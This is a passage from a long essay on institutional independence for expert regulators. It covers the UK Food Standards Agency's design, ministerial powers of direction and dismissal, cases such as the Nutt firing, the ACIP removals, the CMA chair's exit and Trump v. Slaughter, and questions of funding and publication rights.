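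The new structure created a smaller conflict of interest, because the Meat Hygiene Service moved from MAFF to the agency, which would now both run slaughterhouse inspections and judge how well they worked. For this reason, a committee of MPs that examined the draft bill wanted to keep the service separate. Ministers preferred to keep policy and inspection together, but promised that a separate part of the agency would audit the service.

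### What ministers kept

The Act took away the agriculture minister's powers under the main food safety laws and left the health secretary as the lead minister. But two executive agencies of the agriculture ministry (MAFF) went on approving pesticides and veterinary medicines and monitoring their residues in food. The Food Standards Agency gained the right to be consulted and to nominate a member of each relevant expert committee. MAFF therefore remained responsible for both farmers' interest in cheap pesticides and shoppers' interest in avoiding the residues.

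Health ministers kept a considerable role in the agency. They answer MPs' questions about its work and put the laws it proposes before Parliament. During the June 1999 debate, David Maclean, a Conservative MP, asked Brown whether a minister could stand in the way of "a powerful new agency clamouring for new legislation". Brown replied that such decisions were ultimately for ministers and the House of Commons. Similarly, the agency and its Scottish counterpart now assess new food products, but ministers decide whether shops in Great Britain may sell them.

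Section 24 of the Act gives the health secretary a power of direction over the agency, in steps:

1. The health secretary must believe that the agency has seriously failed in one of its duties, such as the duty to consider the costs and benefits of its actions.
2. The health secretary consults the agency and the devolved authorities, then issues a direction with a summary of the reasons for it, and publishes it.
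3. If the agency does not comply, the health secretary can put the direction into effect without it.
4. With the agreement of the devolved authorities, the health secretary can also dismiss every member of the board and run the agency until new members take over.

Ministers can also direct the agency in order to carry out an international agreement, even if they have found no failure. The white paper promised that ministers could not use their powers to stop recommendations that were merely unpopular with the government. In the House of Lords, Baroness Hayman, the minister presenting the bill, defended the power to direct as essential to democratic control and said that the agency would "not be entirely detached from Government" (Hansard, 1999). Baroness Byford, speaking for the Conservatives, complained that the bill did not make ministers publish their directions, though the Act does require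 this.

A determined minister could try to stretch the power to give directions. The agency must publish a statement of its objectives, which ministers must approve. They can add their own objectives or change the agency's wording after consulting it. The agency must have due regard to the statement, and a serious failure to do so is grounds for a direction. Ministers could therefore add an objective about, say, the burden on small food firms, and later accuse the agency of neglecting it.

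A court might object if ministers took this too far, and they would have to give their reasons in public. They could add an objective only by acting jointly with the devolved authorities. Devolution thus gives the agency a protection that a body serving only England would lack, although the purpose of these clauses was to give each government a share of control.

### Food bodies in other countries

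Ireland also put its new food body under the health minister. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland began work in January 1999 with a board that the minister appointed. It signed service contracts with the organisations that already employed the country's food inspectors, including the agriculture department, rather than taking over all the inspectors itself. The department's vets carried on inspecting meat plants, but to standards agreed with the authority, which had no responsibility for selling beef. This was quicker and cheaper than building a new inspectorate, but it means the authority depends on people whose careers lie in the agriculture department.

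The European Union separated the scientists from the people who make the rules. The European Food Safety Authority, created in 2002, publishes risk assessments but cannot ban or approve anything. As Hancock explained to the House of Lords European Union Committee, European Commission officials use the assessment to draft a rule, and a committee of national representatives then discusses it and usually makes the decision. The authority's scientists can therefore report a danger without having to decide what a ban would cost, but they cannot make anyone act on their findings.

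Germany made a similar split in 2002 but kept both halves under the ministry responsible for agriculture. The Federal Institute for Risk Assessment judges how dangerous something is, and the Federal Office of Consumer Protection and Food Safety handles much of the practical response. The ministry still has to consider farmers' interests and still benefits from reassuring findings, but the law forbids it to instruct the institute on its scientific assessments. For a government that wants to avoid a large reorganisation, a clause like this may be the most useful thing to copy.

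New Zealand shows how easily a government can reverse a separation. In 2002 it combined the food safety work of its agriculture and health ministries in a semi-independent authority attached to the agriculture ministry, and in 2007 the authority became a separate department. In 2010 a new government merged it back into the agriculture ministry, hoping to save money and to have one organisation follow food from the farm to the export market. New Zealand exports most of its dairy products and meat, so its government had some reason to see safety and trade as the same task. But alarming announcements can drive foreign buyers away, as unsafe food does, and MAFF had feared this with BSE. In 2018 the ministry gave its food safety staff a separate name and a more visible place, but it did not restore their independence.

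### The case for taking bodies back

All these arrangements reduce accountability. When an MP asks about a decision by the Food Standards Agency, a health minister answers. The board members who made the decision have no seat in the Commons. A minister who wants to avoid blame can truthfully say that the matter was for the agency. The arrangement can also be unfair to ministers, since the public may blame them anyway.

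British governments have acted on this objection since 2025. In March of that year the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the abolition of NHS England, the arm's-length body that ran the health service in England. The Independent's *Quangos could be forced to close or merge under Whitehall review* reports that he argued taxpayers were paying for two layers of bureaucracy, one in NHS England and another in the health department.

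In April the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden ordered a review of every arm's-length body, or "quango". Business News Wales' *Hundreds of Quangos to be Examined for Potential Closure* lists the review's principles, which include that ministers should control policy of national importance and that bodies should not duplicate each other's work or a department's. Under these principles, a clear need for independent advice justifies a separate body, but a need to consult outside groups does not. Departments had to give compelling reasons for keeping each body, although McFadden exempted those that needed to be independent of ministers, such as bodies that scrutinise the government.

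Duplication is a strong argument for closing an arm's-length body when its staff do the same work as a department's. It is a much weaker argument for closing the Food Standards Agency, because the 1999 reform deliberately left most of the government's food safety expertise in one place. Closing the agency would move its experts elsewhere without removing a layer of administration.

National importance is a poor guide to who should decide whether food is safe. Food safety matters to the whole country, yet the government created the agency because ministers had handled it badly. The principle makes more sense if it applies to decisions about what to do about a risk, but not to the scientific judgement of how large the risk is. The review's position on advice is also unclear. The Independent reports that purely advisory bodies would not count as justified, but the published principles say that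 independent advice should be provided at arm's length where there is a clear case for it.

The BSE epidemic is the best counterexample to the claim that direct ministerial control makes a government accountable. Agriculture ministers answered to Parliament for beef throughout the epidemic, but MAFF's early secrecy left MPs with little to question them about. Voters can punish a minister only for what they know about. An agency that publishes its evidence may therefore give voters more to judge a minister by, even though the minister controls less.

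Abolition has also proved harder than the announcements suggested. London Loves Business' *‘Active government’ or more Whitehall chaos?* reports that ministers meant to move NHS England's staff into the civil service, but the plan failed because its managers earned more than their counterparts in the health department. Ministers instead set up a new public body so that staff could keep their contracts. The health secretary, Yvette Cooper, has called this arrangement temporary.

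The government said in 2025 that the difficulty of amending separate laws had held back earlier reforms, and that it would consider what new legislation the review might need. The Public Bodies Act 2011 is a precedent for such legislation. It let ministers abolish or merge many named bodies by order, with less scrutiny than a separate Act for each would have brought. Being set up by statute therefore protects a body from a minister acting alone, but gives it little protection from a government with a secure majority that can pass one bill covering many bodies.

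The review has continued and broadened under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham. On 23 November 2026 Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, said that ministers were considering all arm's-length bodies and might close them, pass their work to local government or bring them back into departments. According to London Loves Business' *Natural England faces abolition as ministers prepare sweeping assault on quangos*, she argued that the country could not carry on with a system in which politicians "can't take responsibility" for what voters had elected them to do. She confirmed that there would be fewer bodies but would not say which would go. Newspapers have named Natural England, the wildlife and landscape regulator for England, as a candidate. The Conservatives had already promised in October to abolish both it and the Environment Agency, so the objection now has support from both Labour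 and the Conservatives.

Sam Richards, who runs the pro-building campaign group Britain Remade and shares the government's frustration, cautiously welcomed the idea of closing Natural England but warned that this would achieve little if the habitat rules the agency enforces stayed the same. Craig Bennett of The Wildlife Trusts, a conservation charity, disputes that regulators hold back growth. In FarmingUK's *Natural England faces axe as ministers consider major shake-up*, he counts the plans as the seventh such review in sixteen years. The Institute for Government's *Natural England, quango culls and the choices that ministers must consider* (December 2026) urges ministers to be completely sure of their intentions before they abolish anything. Burnham's ten-year plan for the country, which is expected to cover arm's-length bodies, may not appear until January 2027.

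## Protecting appointments, budgets and staff

Ministers can usually change what an expert body does without abolishing it. They usually choose its chair, decide whether the chair gets another term and influence its budget. Their officials may also supply some of its staff, lawyers and press officers. Two bodies with the same legal form can differ a lot in these respects. Most of these powers are reasonable in themselves, since somebody has to appoint people and control public money, but they can distort a body's judgement if whoever holds them cares what it concludes.

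### Choosing the chair

For most senior public appointments in the UK, a panel assesses the applicants and the minister chooses from those the panel considers good enough. The minister can also choose someone the panel rejected, but must first consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees the system, and then defend the choice publicly. For some important posts, a committee of MPs questions the preferred candidate and publishes its opinion. These hearings are non-binding, according to the notes to the Department for Business & Trade's *Doug Gurr selected as preferred candidate for Chair of CMA*.

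Parliament has more say over the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the public finances. The Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. Government MPs usually have a majority on the committee, so a determined Chancellor might still get that consent, but would have to persuade MPs who are not responsible for a department.

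Ministers can also exert control less visibly, through their power over reappointment. A single long term removes the temptation to please the minister in the hope of a second. The head of the National Audit Office, for example, serves ten years and cannot be reappointed. The drawback is that a government may lose a good chair when the term ends, or have to keep a poor one until then.

### How long a new government waits for a majority

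For-cause removal, which lets ministers dismiss board members only for stated reasons such as misconduct, makes a new government wait for vacancies before it can appoint its own members. Suppose a board has five members on five-year terms, with one term ending each year, and a new government takes office six months before the next vacancy. If nobody leaves early and the government fills each vacancy with someone who shares its views, its appointees will hold a majority after two and a half years. If it could dismiss members at will, it could replace them without waiting for their terms to end.

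| Time in office | Government's appointees under for-cause removal | Government's appointees if it can dismiss at will |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0 | Up to 5 |
| 6 months | 1 | Up to 5 |
| 18 months | 2 | Up to 5 |
| 30 months | 3 (a majority) | Up to 5 |

The wait would be anything from two to three years, depending on when the first vacancy came. More generally, if a board has $n$ seats, evenly spaced terms of $T$ years and a majority of $m$, the wait $W$ satisfies

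$$\frac{(m-1)T}{n} \le W \le \frac{mT}{n}.$$

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members on seven-year terms. If terms were evenly spaced and no one resigned, a new president would wait between 2.8 and 4.2 years for three vacancies, a majority of the seats, possibly longer than a four-year presidential term.

The example overstates the protection that for-cause removal gives in one respect. If members can serve a second term, the three whose terms end in the first 30 months may all want the government to reappoint them. The government could then have a cooperative majority before appointing anyone. Early departures also shorten its wait for a majority of its own appointees. If a member with more than four years left resigns as soon as the government takes office, that majority comes a year sooner.

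The length of members' terms hardly matters if the government can dismiss them at will. The government may not even need to appoint replacements to gain control. If two members of a five-person board already agree with it, dismissing the other three leaves it in control, though the threat of dismissal alone may be enough to change their votes.

### Dismissing an adviser

UK ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal classification, which determines the maximum penalties for possessing or selling it. But they can reject its advice. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's recommendation, and a few weeks later it rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy into a less strict one.

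The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, had already annoyed the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, with an article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. In October 2009 a research centre at King's College London published a lecture in which Nutt criticised the cannabis decision and ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, asked him to resign on 30 October.

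Johnson argued that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. This argument is serious because ministers need to be able to speak frankly to advisers, and the public may not notice whether a chair is speaking for the council or as a private academic. But Nutt was lecturing on his own subject, and most of what he said about relative harms concerned evidence that the council existed to assess. Johnson could dismiss him without showing misconduct or putting his reasons to anyone independent. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

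After protests from scientists, the government published its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. Under them, advisers are free to publish their research and to explain their advice publicly even when it conflicts with policy, but they should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair before deciding, and the government should explain its decision publicly.

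The principles would have helped Nutt, but they might not have prevented his dismissal. Under them, advisers and ministers should also avoid undermining mutual trust, and Johnson could have accused Nutt of doing that. The principles have no statutory force and do not restrict dismissal. In 2011 Parliament removed a requirement for the council to include members from particular fields, such as medicine and chemistry, which gave home secretaries a freer choice of members.

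### Replacing a whole committee

The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its votes affect which vaccines most private insurers must provide free. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members. The US health department said that the Biden administration had appointed all of them, including 13 in 2024, and that without the removals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028 (HHS, 2025).

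The complaint has some merit. Members normally serve four years, so if their terms had been evenly spaced, a new government could have filled nine of the 17 seats within about two years. The rush of appointments in 2024 added roughly a year to that wait. This would justify a rule about spacing appointments, but it is a weak reason to dismiss every member, including those whose terms were about to end.

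Kennedy's other reason was conflicts of interest, his main justification in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (2025). But CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* that the department identified no conflicts among those members in its statement. An official who suspects a conflict can examine that member's interests and, if necessary, keep them out of a vote. Because Kennedy removed all 17 members together, he did not have to prove that any one of them had a conflict.

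The removed members had little legal protection, but medical groups challenged their replacements under a law requiring federal advisory committees to be balanced. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees and set aside votes the new committee had taken. He called Kennedy's choices "distinctly unqualified". Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the administration appealed only against the block on the appointees. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them.

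Rules about who may sit on a committee can therefore restrain a minister where rules about dismissal do not. But Murphy's order left the committee unable to meet, and Kennedy has still not seated replacements. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that regulators approved a new flu vaccine in August 2026, but without a recommendation from the committee, many private insurers do not have to cover it, and some patients have paid for it themselves.

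### When a chair resigns

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a non-ministerial department, like the Food Standards Agency. Marcus Bokkerink began a five-year term as its chair in 2022, according to The Water Report's *Growth-focused former Amazon boss appointed as interim CMA chair* (2025). In January 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and the business secretary met leading regulators to hear their ideas for economic growth, and were reportedly disappointed by the CMA's proposals. On 21 January ministers announced that Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's UK business, would take over as interim chair. The UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) presented the change as part of its "push for growth".

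In UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), the business secretary told MPs that he had accepted Bokkerink's resignation. Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025) quotes Reeves as saying that Bokkerink believed he should make way for someone who shared the government's mission. Journalists were blunter, and Civil Service World's headline, *Ministers oust CMA chair*, is typical. In his parting statement, reported by Retail Week, Bokkerink warned that competition authorities could become vulnerable to "short-term expediency or vested interests".

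If ministers did push Bokkerink out, a for-cause rule would not have stopped them, because nobody has to give grounds for a resignation. A chair who refuses to resign would have to run the organisation without the confidence of the ministers who influence its budget and can change its powers. Requiring the departing chair and the minister each to explain the departure to a parliamentary committee would be a partial remedy, because it would make it harder for them to agree on a polite but false explanation.

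Ministers have a legitimate interest in competition policy. The government can tell the CMA what to prioritise by publishing a "strategic steer", which voters can judge. Changing the chair is less transparent, because staff must guess which decisions prompted the change. Gurr served as interim chair for thirteen months and then won an open competition for the permanent post, which he has held since 27 February 2026.

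Mondaq's *Confirmation Of CMA Permanent Chair Highlights The Political Tightrope* reports that the committee of MPs that examined the candidate for chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was worried that the CMA had vetoed no mergers over the previous year, for the first time since 2017. This is weak evidence of political pressure, since the CMA also vetoed none in 2017, without a similar change of chair. The committee approved the appointment, but its chair insisted that "operational independence must be protected in fact, not just in theory".

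### Trump v. Slaughter

American commissioners seemed to have the strongest protection. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about a fired FTC commissioner. Congress later gave members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the same protection.

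On 13 June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose term was due to run until 2029. The email dismissing him gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when "leaders are rowing in the same direction". Trump had appointed Hanson in 2020, according to the news site NOTUS, and Joe Biden had made him chair the following year. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

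Three weeks earlier, Trump had blamed the NRC for approving too few reactors and ordered it to carry out a wholesale revision of its safety rules in coordination with White House officials. Slow licensing has drawbacks, and a president may reasonably want to speed it up. But a commissioner deciding whether a particular reactor was safe now had to consider Hanson's firing.

The case that settled the law concerned the FTC. The commission had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which left two from each party. In March Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her while it considered the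 case, which kept her out of office for more than a year even though a statute and a 90-year-old precedent supported her.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the limit on removing Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and the majority considered all of this executive work. The court also overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

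Roberts left several matters outside the ruling:

- The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may be different because of its distinct history.
- The court did not decide about specialist courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges lack the lifetime tenure of ordinary federal judges.
- A body that exercises no executive power need not be under the president's control. Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work.

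On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow and says the court faulted the administration for firing Governor Lisa Cook without first letting her argue her case.

The majority's main practical argument was that voters know whom to blame if one person controls the executive. Roberts added that a regulator free of the president tends to become more dependent on Congress, quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the dissenters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She also asked why only an agency that manages money should qualify for an exception. That is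 a good question for safety regulators, because presidents can be as tempted to play down a hazard before an election as to push for lower interest rates.

The ruling formally concerned only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) goes further and lists the NRC among the agencies that have lost their protection. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics of the ruling expect presidents to use it against the NRC. It is less clear whether a president can directly fire officials below the commissioners, but a president can tell an agency's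 head to fire them and dismiss a head who refuses.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. The effect of a supermajority rule would depend on its wording. Suppose a five-seat commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other. If a decision needs four votes, the president's party must persuade at least one member of the other party. But if it needs four-fifths of the members present, the president can fire the two members from the other party, and the remaining three can meet the requirement by themselves.

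These rules also make it easier to paralyse an agency. A paralysed NRC would at least keep an unsafe reactor from opening, because no new reactor can run without a licence. But a paralysed food regulator would leave the public exposed, because food already on sale stays on sale until somebody acts. Protection can also be informal. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who wants a US commission for AI, suggests in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that a president could publicly promise to dismiss its members only for cause, though no court could enforce the promise.

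Under *Slaughter*, Congress may be able to protect advisers better than regulators. It could perhaps give secure terms to members of a panel that only investigates hazards and reports to Congress, but probably not to members of a commission that can order a company to stop an activity. The UK does not have this problem because its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

### Who pays

Ministers can punish a body that depends on general taxation by cutting its budget. They rarely have to explain the cut, because they can say, often truthfully, that every department is saving money. The MPs who examined Gurr's appointment were worried about budget restraint that was forcing the CMA to cut staff, but this does not show that ministers were punishing it. It would be stronger evidence of punishment if a body's budget fell further than those of similar bodies and the cut came soon after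 a dispute.

Fees from industry reduce the burden on taxpayers and can make a regulator's income less dependent on ministers, though not always. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. Fees can also give firms influence over the regulator, depending on how they are charged. A levy that every firm must pay by law gives no single firm much influence, unless two or three large firms pay most of it. A fee for each application is riskier if applicants can go to another regulator. Under one European procedure, a drug company can choose which country's regulator leads the assessment of a new medicine, so agencies that depend on fees have a reason to be quick and agreeable.

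The US Food and Drug Administration has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992. Every five years it negotiates the fees and its review deadlines with the industry, and Congress then renews the law. The money let the agency hire many more reviewers, and patients got new drugs sooner. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency's staff disputed the data. If Carpenter and colleagues were right, the harm came mainly from the deadlines attached to the fees, and a government could keep the fees but set the deadlines without the industry.

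A multi-year settlement fixes a regulator's budget for several years, whether the money comes from taxes or fees. The Office for Budget Responsibility has one, partly to protect it from the Treasury, whose policies it has to assess. But a regulator may still hesitate to publish something unwelcome in the year its settlement is due for renewal. A budget frozen in cash terms for three years also loses about 8.5 per cent of its real value if prices rise by 3 per cent a year, and new duties can stretch it further.

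The most robust way to fund a safety regulator is probably a compulsory levy on the whole industry, with the total fixed for several years and the regulator's own funding request published. Ministers could still give the regulator less than it asked for, but the shortfall would be public. A levy is harder to use in a new industry, where there may be too few firms to share the cost, and taxes may have to pay for the early years.

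### Pay, lawyers and press officers

A regulator with enough money may still be unable to spend it on the right people. In the UK, government pay rules restrict what most public bodies can offer, and the Treasury has to approve the highest salaries. These limits save money and avoid bad publicity. But if companies pay nuclear engineers twice as much as the regulator does, the regulator will keep losing experienced staff to the firms it inspects, and some inspectors will be thinking about a job at those firms while inspecting them.

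Borrowing staff from the sponsoring department is cheaper than competing for specialists, and new bodies often have little choice. The risk to independence is greatest when staff who will soon return to the department draft the advice. Japan's nuclear regulator has a "no return" rule, but this would be too strict for a small body that needs civil servants for only a year or two. Such a body could use borrowed staff for finance or administration, employ its own scientists, and have its chief executive write everyone's performance reviews.

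Sharing lawyers with the government matters most when a regulator and its minister disagree about what the law allows. Many British public bodies use the Government Legal Department, which also acts for ministers. Its lawyers have professional duties to each client, but a regulator that wants to test a minister's view of the regulator's powers needs separate advice and the money to pay for it. In the United States, an executive order of February 2025 made the president's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law binding on the staff of independent agencies. It also requires those agencies to send major regulations to the White House for review, and since *Slaughter* the president can fire a commissioner who refuses to comply.

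A committee without its own press officer has to rely on its department to explain its findings. Even if the department distorts nothing, it can answer reporters slowly or describe a disagreement as a technical detail. The 2010 principles give advisers the right to speak to the media independently of the government. They also encourage advisers to seek independent media advice on substantial pieces of work, but a small committee can get that advice only if somebody pays for it.

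### Industry experience on the board

A board protected from ministers may still need protection from industry. In its 1998 white paper on the Food Standards Agency, the government promised that people with potential conflicts of interest would always be a minority on the agency's board. Ten years later Erik Millstone, who blamed MAFF's closeness to farming in his work on BSE, and Tim Lang, a professor of food policy, argued in *The Lancet* that ministers had broken this promise. The University of Sussex's *Ministers failing public on independence of Food Standards Agency says scientist* (2008) summarises their argument that current or former employees of the food, agricultural chemicals and veterinary drug industries dominated the board.

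The strength of the criticism depends on whether former employees count. Someone who left a supermarket ten years ago and owns no shares in it gains nothing from a lenient decision, but may still share its assumptions about what is practical or have friends who work there. If ministers excluded all such people, they would lose members who know how a factory works and can tell when a company is exaggerating the cost of a new rule.

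The agency's rules partly address Millstone and Lang's criticism. Before appointing anyone, ministers must consider whether the person's interests are likely to affect their work, and the agency publishes members' interests and holds its board meetings in public. These safeguards work well against specific conflicts, such as a member owning shares in a company whose product is under discussion. They do much less to prevent bias when most members have had similar careers, because the board as a whole can lean one way even if every member is honest and has nothing to declare.

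Gurr's appointment raised the same difficulty at the CMA, and MPs asked about his years at Amazon. He can stay out of a case about Amazon, but a chair also helps decide how much effort the CMA puts into overseeing large technology companies, and cannot easily step aside from that. Ministers could reduce the problem by limiting the number of members with recent careers in the regulated industry, defining "recent" in advance and counting former employees as well as current ones. If the 1998 white paper had included such a definition, anyone could have checked in 2008 whether ministers had kept their promise.

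## Deciding who assesses, who decides and who publishes

A board with its own money and members in secure posts can still achieve little if its founding law gives it the wrong job. The people drafting that law have to settle whether the board will only assess how large a risk is or also decide what to do about it, and whether it can publish its views.

Risk assessment is the scientific judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is. Risk management is the decision on what to do about it, which also depends on cost, benefit and public values. Heather Hancock, then chair of the Food Standards Agency, used raw milk, which farmers sell without heat treatment, to explain the difference to the House of Lords European Union Committee. The science of the danger had not changed since the agency last set its controls, but more people were drinking raw milk, a few had fallen ill, and farmers could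 now sell it from vending machines. So the agency's board had to reconsider whether warning labels were enough and how much risk people should be free to take.

### One body or two

The European Food Safety Authority only assesses risks. For some products, including genetically modified foods, EU law requires the European Commission to explain any draft decision that departs from the authority's opinion. In Britain, the Food Standards Agency's board uses its scientific committees' assessments to work out a response, which it either carries out or recommends to ministers.

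The main argument for separating risk assessment from decision-making is that people who expect to defend a decision may adjust the science to make the decision easier. If ministers had asked Southwood's working party on BSE only how dangerous cattle brain was, it would have had no recommendation to soften for the agriculture ministry. Separation also makes responsibility clear, because when scientists publish a worrying assessment and politicians choose a lax rule, anyone can see that the politicians chose it. Erik Millstone, who helped to write the first proposal for the agency, complained to the peers that an agency with both jobs is in effect "advising itself".

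But assessments contain value judgements too. Millstone's own example was beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. American assessors considered the risk to average healthy adults, while European assessors also considered vulnerable groups and found risks. Suppose an additive harms one in 1,000 children who eat it and no adults, and a fifth of the people who eat it are children. Scientists could accurately report a risk of one in 5,000 for all consumers or one in 1,000 for children, and the second figure would make a ban look far more urgent. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food conceded in its 1998 white paper that where the science is uncertain, "an element of political judgement is inevitably involved".

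Separation still has a purpose, but somebody has to make those choices openly. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for the United Nations, recommends that risk managers make such choices in advance, after consulting the scientists. A minister could then specify which groups the scientists must consider without having any say in what they find.

The other objection is that politicians can ignore a body that only gives advice, or be too busy to deal with its advice. Hancock told the peers that over six months in 2017 and 2018 the EU's working groups had looked at 434 food and feed matters, and the committee of national representatives had taken 79 decisions, about three a week. Most were on obscure subjects, such as the wavelength of light for raising vitamin D in mushrooms. She wanted the agency to take decisions like these itself after Britain left the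 EU, and to send ministers a public recommendation on contentious subjects such as hormone-treated beef. Ministers instead kept the final say on all new food products, including the obscure ones. No minister can study three such files a week with much care, so officials will probably make most of the decisions for the minister to approve.

Hancock's plan depended on who separated the technical questions from the contentious ones. She proposed a committee that would include other departments, which Tim Smith, a former chief executive of the agency, called "a recipe for interference". Millstone wanted the public health minister to sit on the agency's board, so that ministers would at least have to exert their influence in public. That might work if the minister were willing to argue openly, but it would not stop a minister from lobbying the chair privately before a meeting.

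### The right to publish

An adviser with no power to decide can still have considerable influence if it controls publication. In Britain, *Food Standards Act 1999, Section 19* (1999) lets the Food Standards Agency publish its advice to ministers, the results of its surveys and inspections, and "any other information in its possession (whatever its source)". It may not publish if doing so would break data protection law or any other law, breach an EU obligation, or be in contempt of court. Otherwise, the agency itself must judge whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest. It need not consider a local council's confidentiality if the information concerns how well the council enforces food law.

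Section 19 of the Act makes the agency's power to publish "free from any prohibition on publication that would apply apart from this section". A minister who marks the agency's advice "confidential" therefore gives the board something to consider but does not stop it from publishing. Under section 25, ministers can also lift legal bars that prevent the agency from publishing, as the *Food Standards Act 1999 Explanatory Notes* describe.

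The agency's right to publish has gaps, however. The agency is allowed to publish but not required to, so a timid board can legally stay silent. It also cannot publish what "another law" forbids, and this includes regulations as well as Acts. A minister with suitable powers under another Act could therefore legally create a new restriction, though doing so would be conspicuous.

Ministers' commitment to explain themselves also weakened as the plan became law. In the white paper, they promised that if they rejected the agency's advice they would "have to explain their reasons to the public and to Parliament". According to the official notes to the *Food Standards Act 1999*, ministers "would normally be expected to explain" a refusal. Section 19 of the Act does not require them to explain, or even to reply.

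The agency has used its freedom widely. Its board meets in public and publishes its agendas, papers and decisions, according to the Food Standards Agency's *FSA Board Meetings* (2026). Emily Miles, a former chief executive, says in *FSA's Emily Miles asks "Why do we need transparency?"* that the papers come out two weeks ahead, and that she knows of no other departmental board in Whitehall that works this way. She admits that this can make other parts of government uncomfortable. For example, the agency reported publicly on its preparations for leaving the EU long before other departments did. Its scientific committees also meet in public. Millstone praised this practice, which most of the European authority's expert panels had not adopted by 2018.

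Open meetings make it hard for a minister to suppress a recommendation or rewrite it afterwards, but they don't show what happened beforehand. Hancock and two of her predecessors told the peers that ministers had not influenced the agency's decisions, and Hancock said that none had ever tried with her. But Smith recalled occasions when health ministers had taken a view against the evidence and people had to persuade them otherwise "in the background". In his account, the outcome followed the evidence, but nobody watching the board would have known that ministers had disagreed.

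### Folic acid, from committee to loaf

Folic acid, a vitamin, reduces the risk of neural tube defects such as spina bifida if a woman takes it before conception and in early pregnancy. About half of British pregnancies are unplanned, so many women start taking it too late. Adding the vitamin to flour would reach them. The Food Standards Agency's *Folic acid* estimates that neural tube defects affect 700 to 900 pregnancies a year in the UK.

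The government's nutrition committee favoured adding it in 2000, but the agency decided against. Two members of the committee wrote to a newspaper asking the agency to think again, and NutraIngredients' *FSA stands by folic acid decision* (2002) reports that its chair, John Krebs, defended the decision. A body that manages risk as well as assessing it can evidently overrule scientists without any help from ministers. The agency later changed its mind, and its new advice then went through these stages:

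1. The Department of Health and the agency asked a successor committee, the Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition, to review the evidence. A department that feared the answer could have declined to ask, or asked something narrower.
2. In December 2006 the committee recommended that the law should require millers to add folic acid to flour. Ministers could do little at this point unless they controlled the committee's staff or its data.
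3. In June 2007 the agency's board agreed at an open meeting to recommend adding the vitamin to bread or flour, with limits on how much manufacturers could add to other foods. It had also considered consumer research, the experience of other countries and a report from the Institute for Science and Society on whether such a recommendation would be "ethically defensible". A minister could not quietly alter advice that the public had watched the board agree.
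4. The Department of Health was then free to act as it saw fit, as NutraIngredients' *Folic acid in the UK* (2007) put it. In October 2007 England's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, asked the committee to look more closely at two studies of bowel cancer. According to Newsfood's *FSA* (2007), the committee had already considered results from both and found them unclear.
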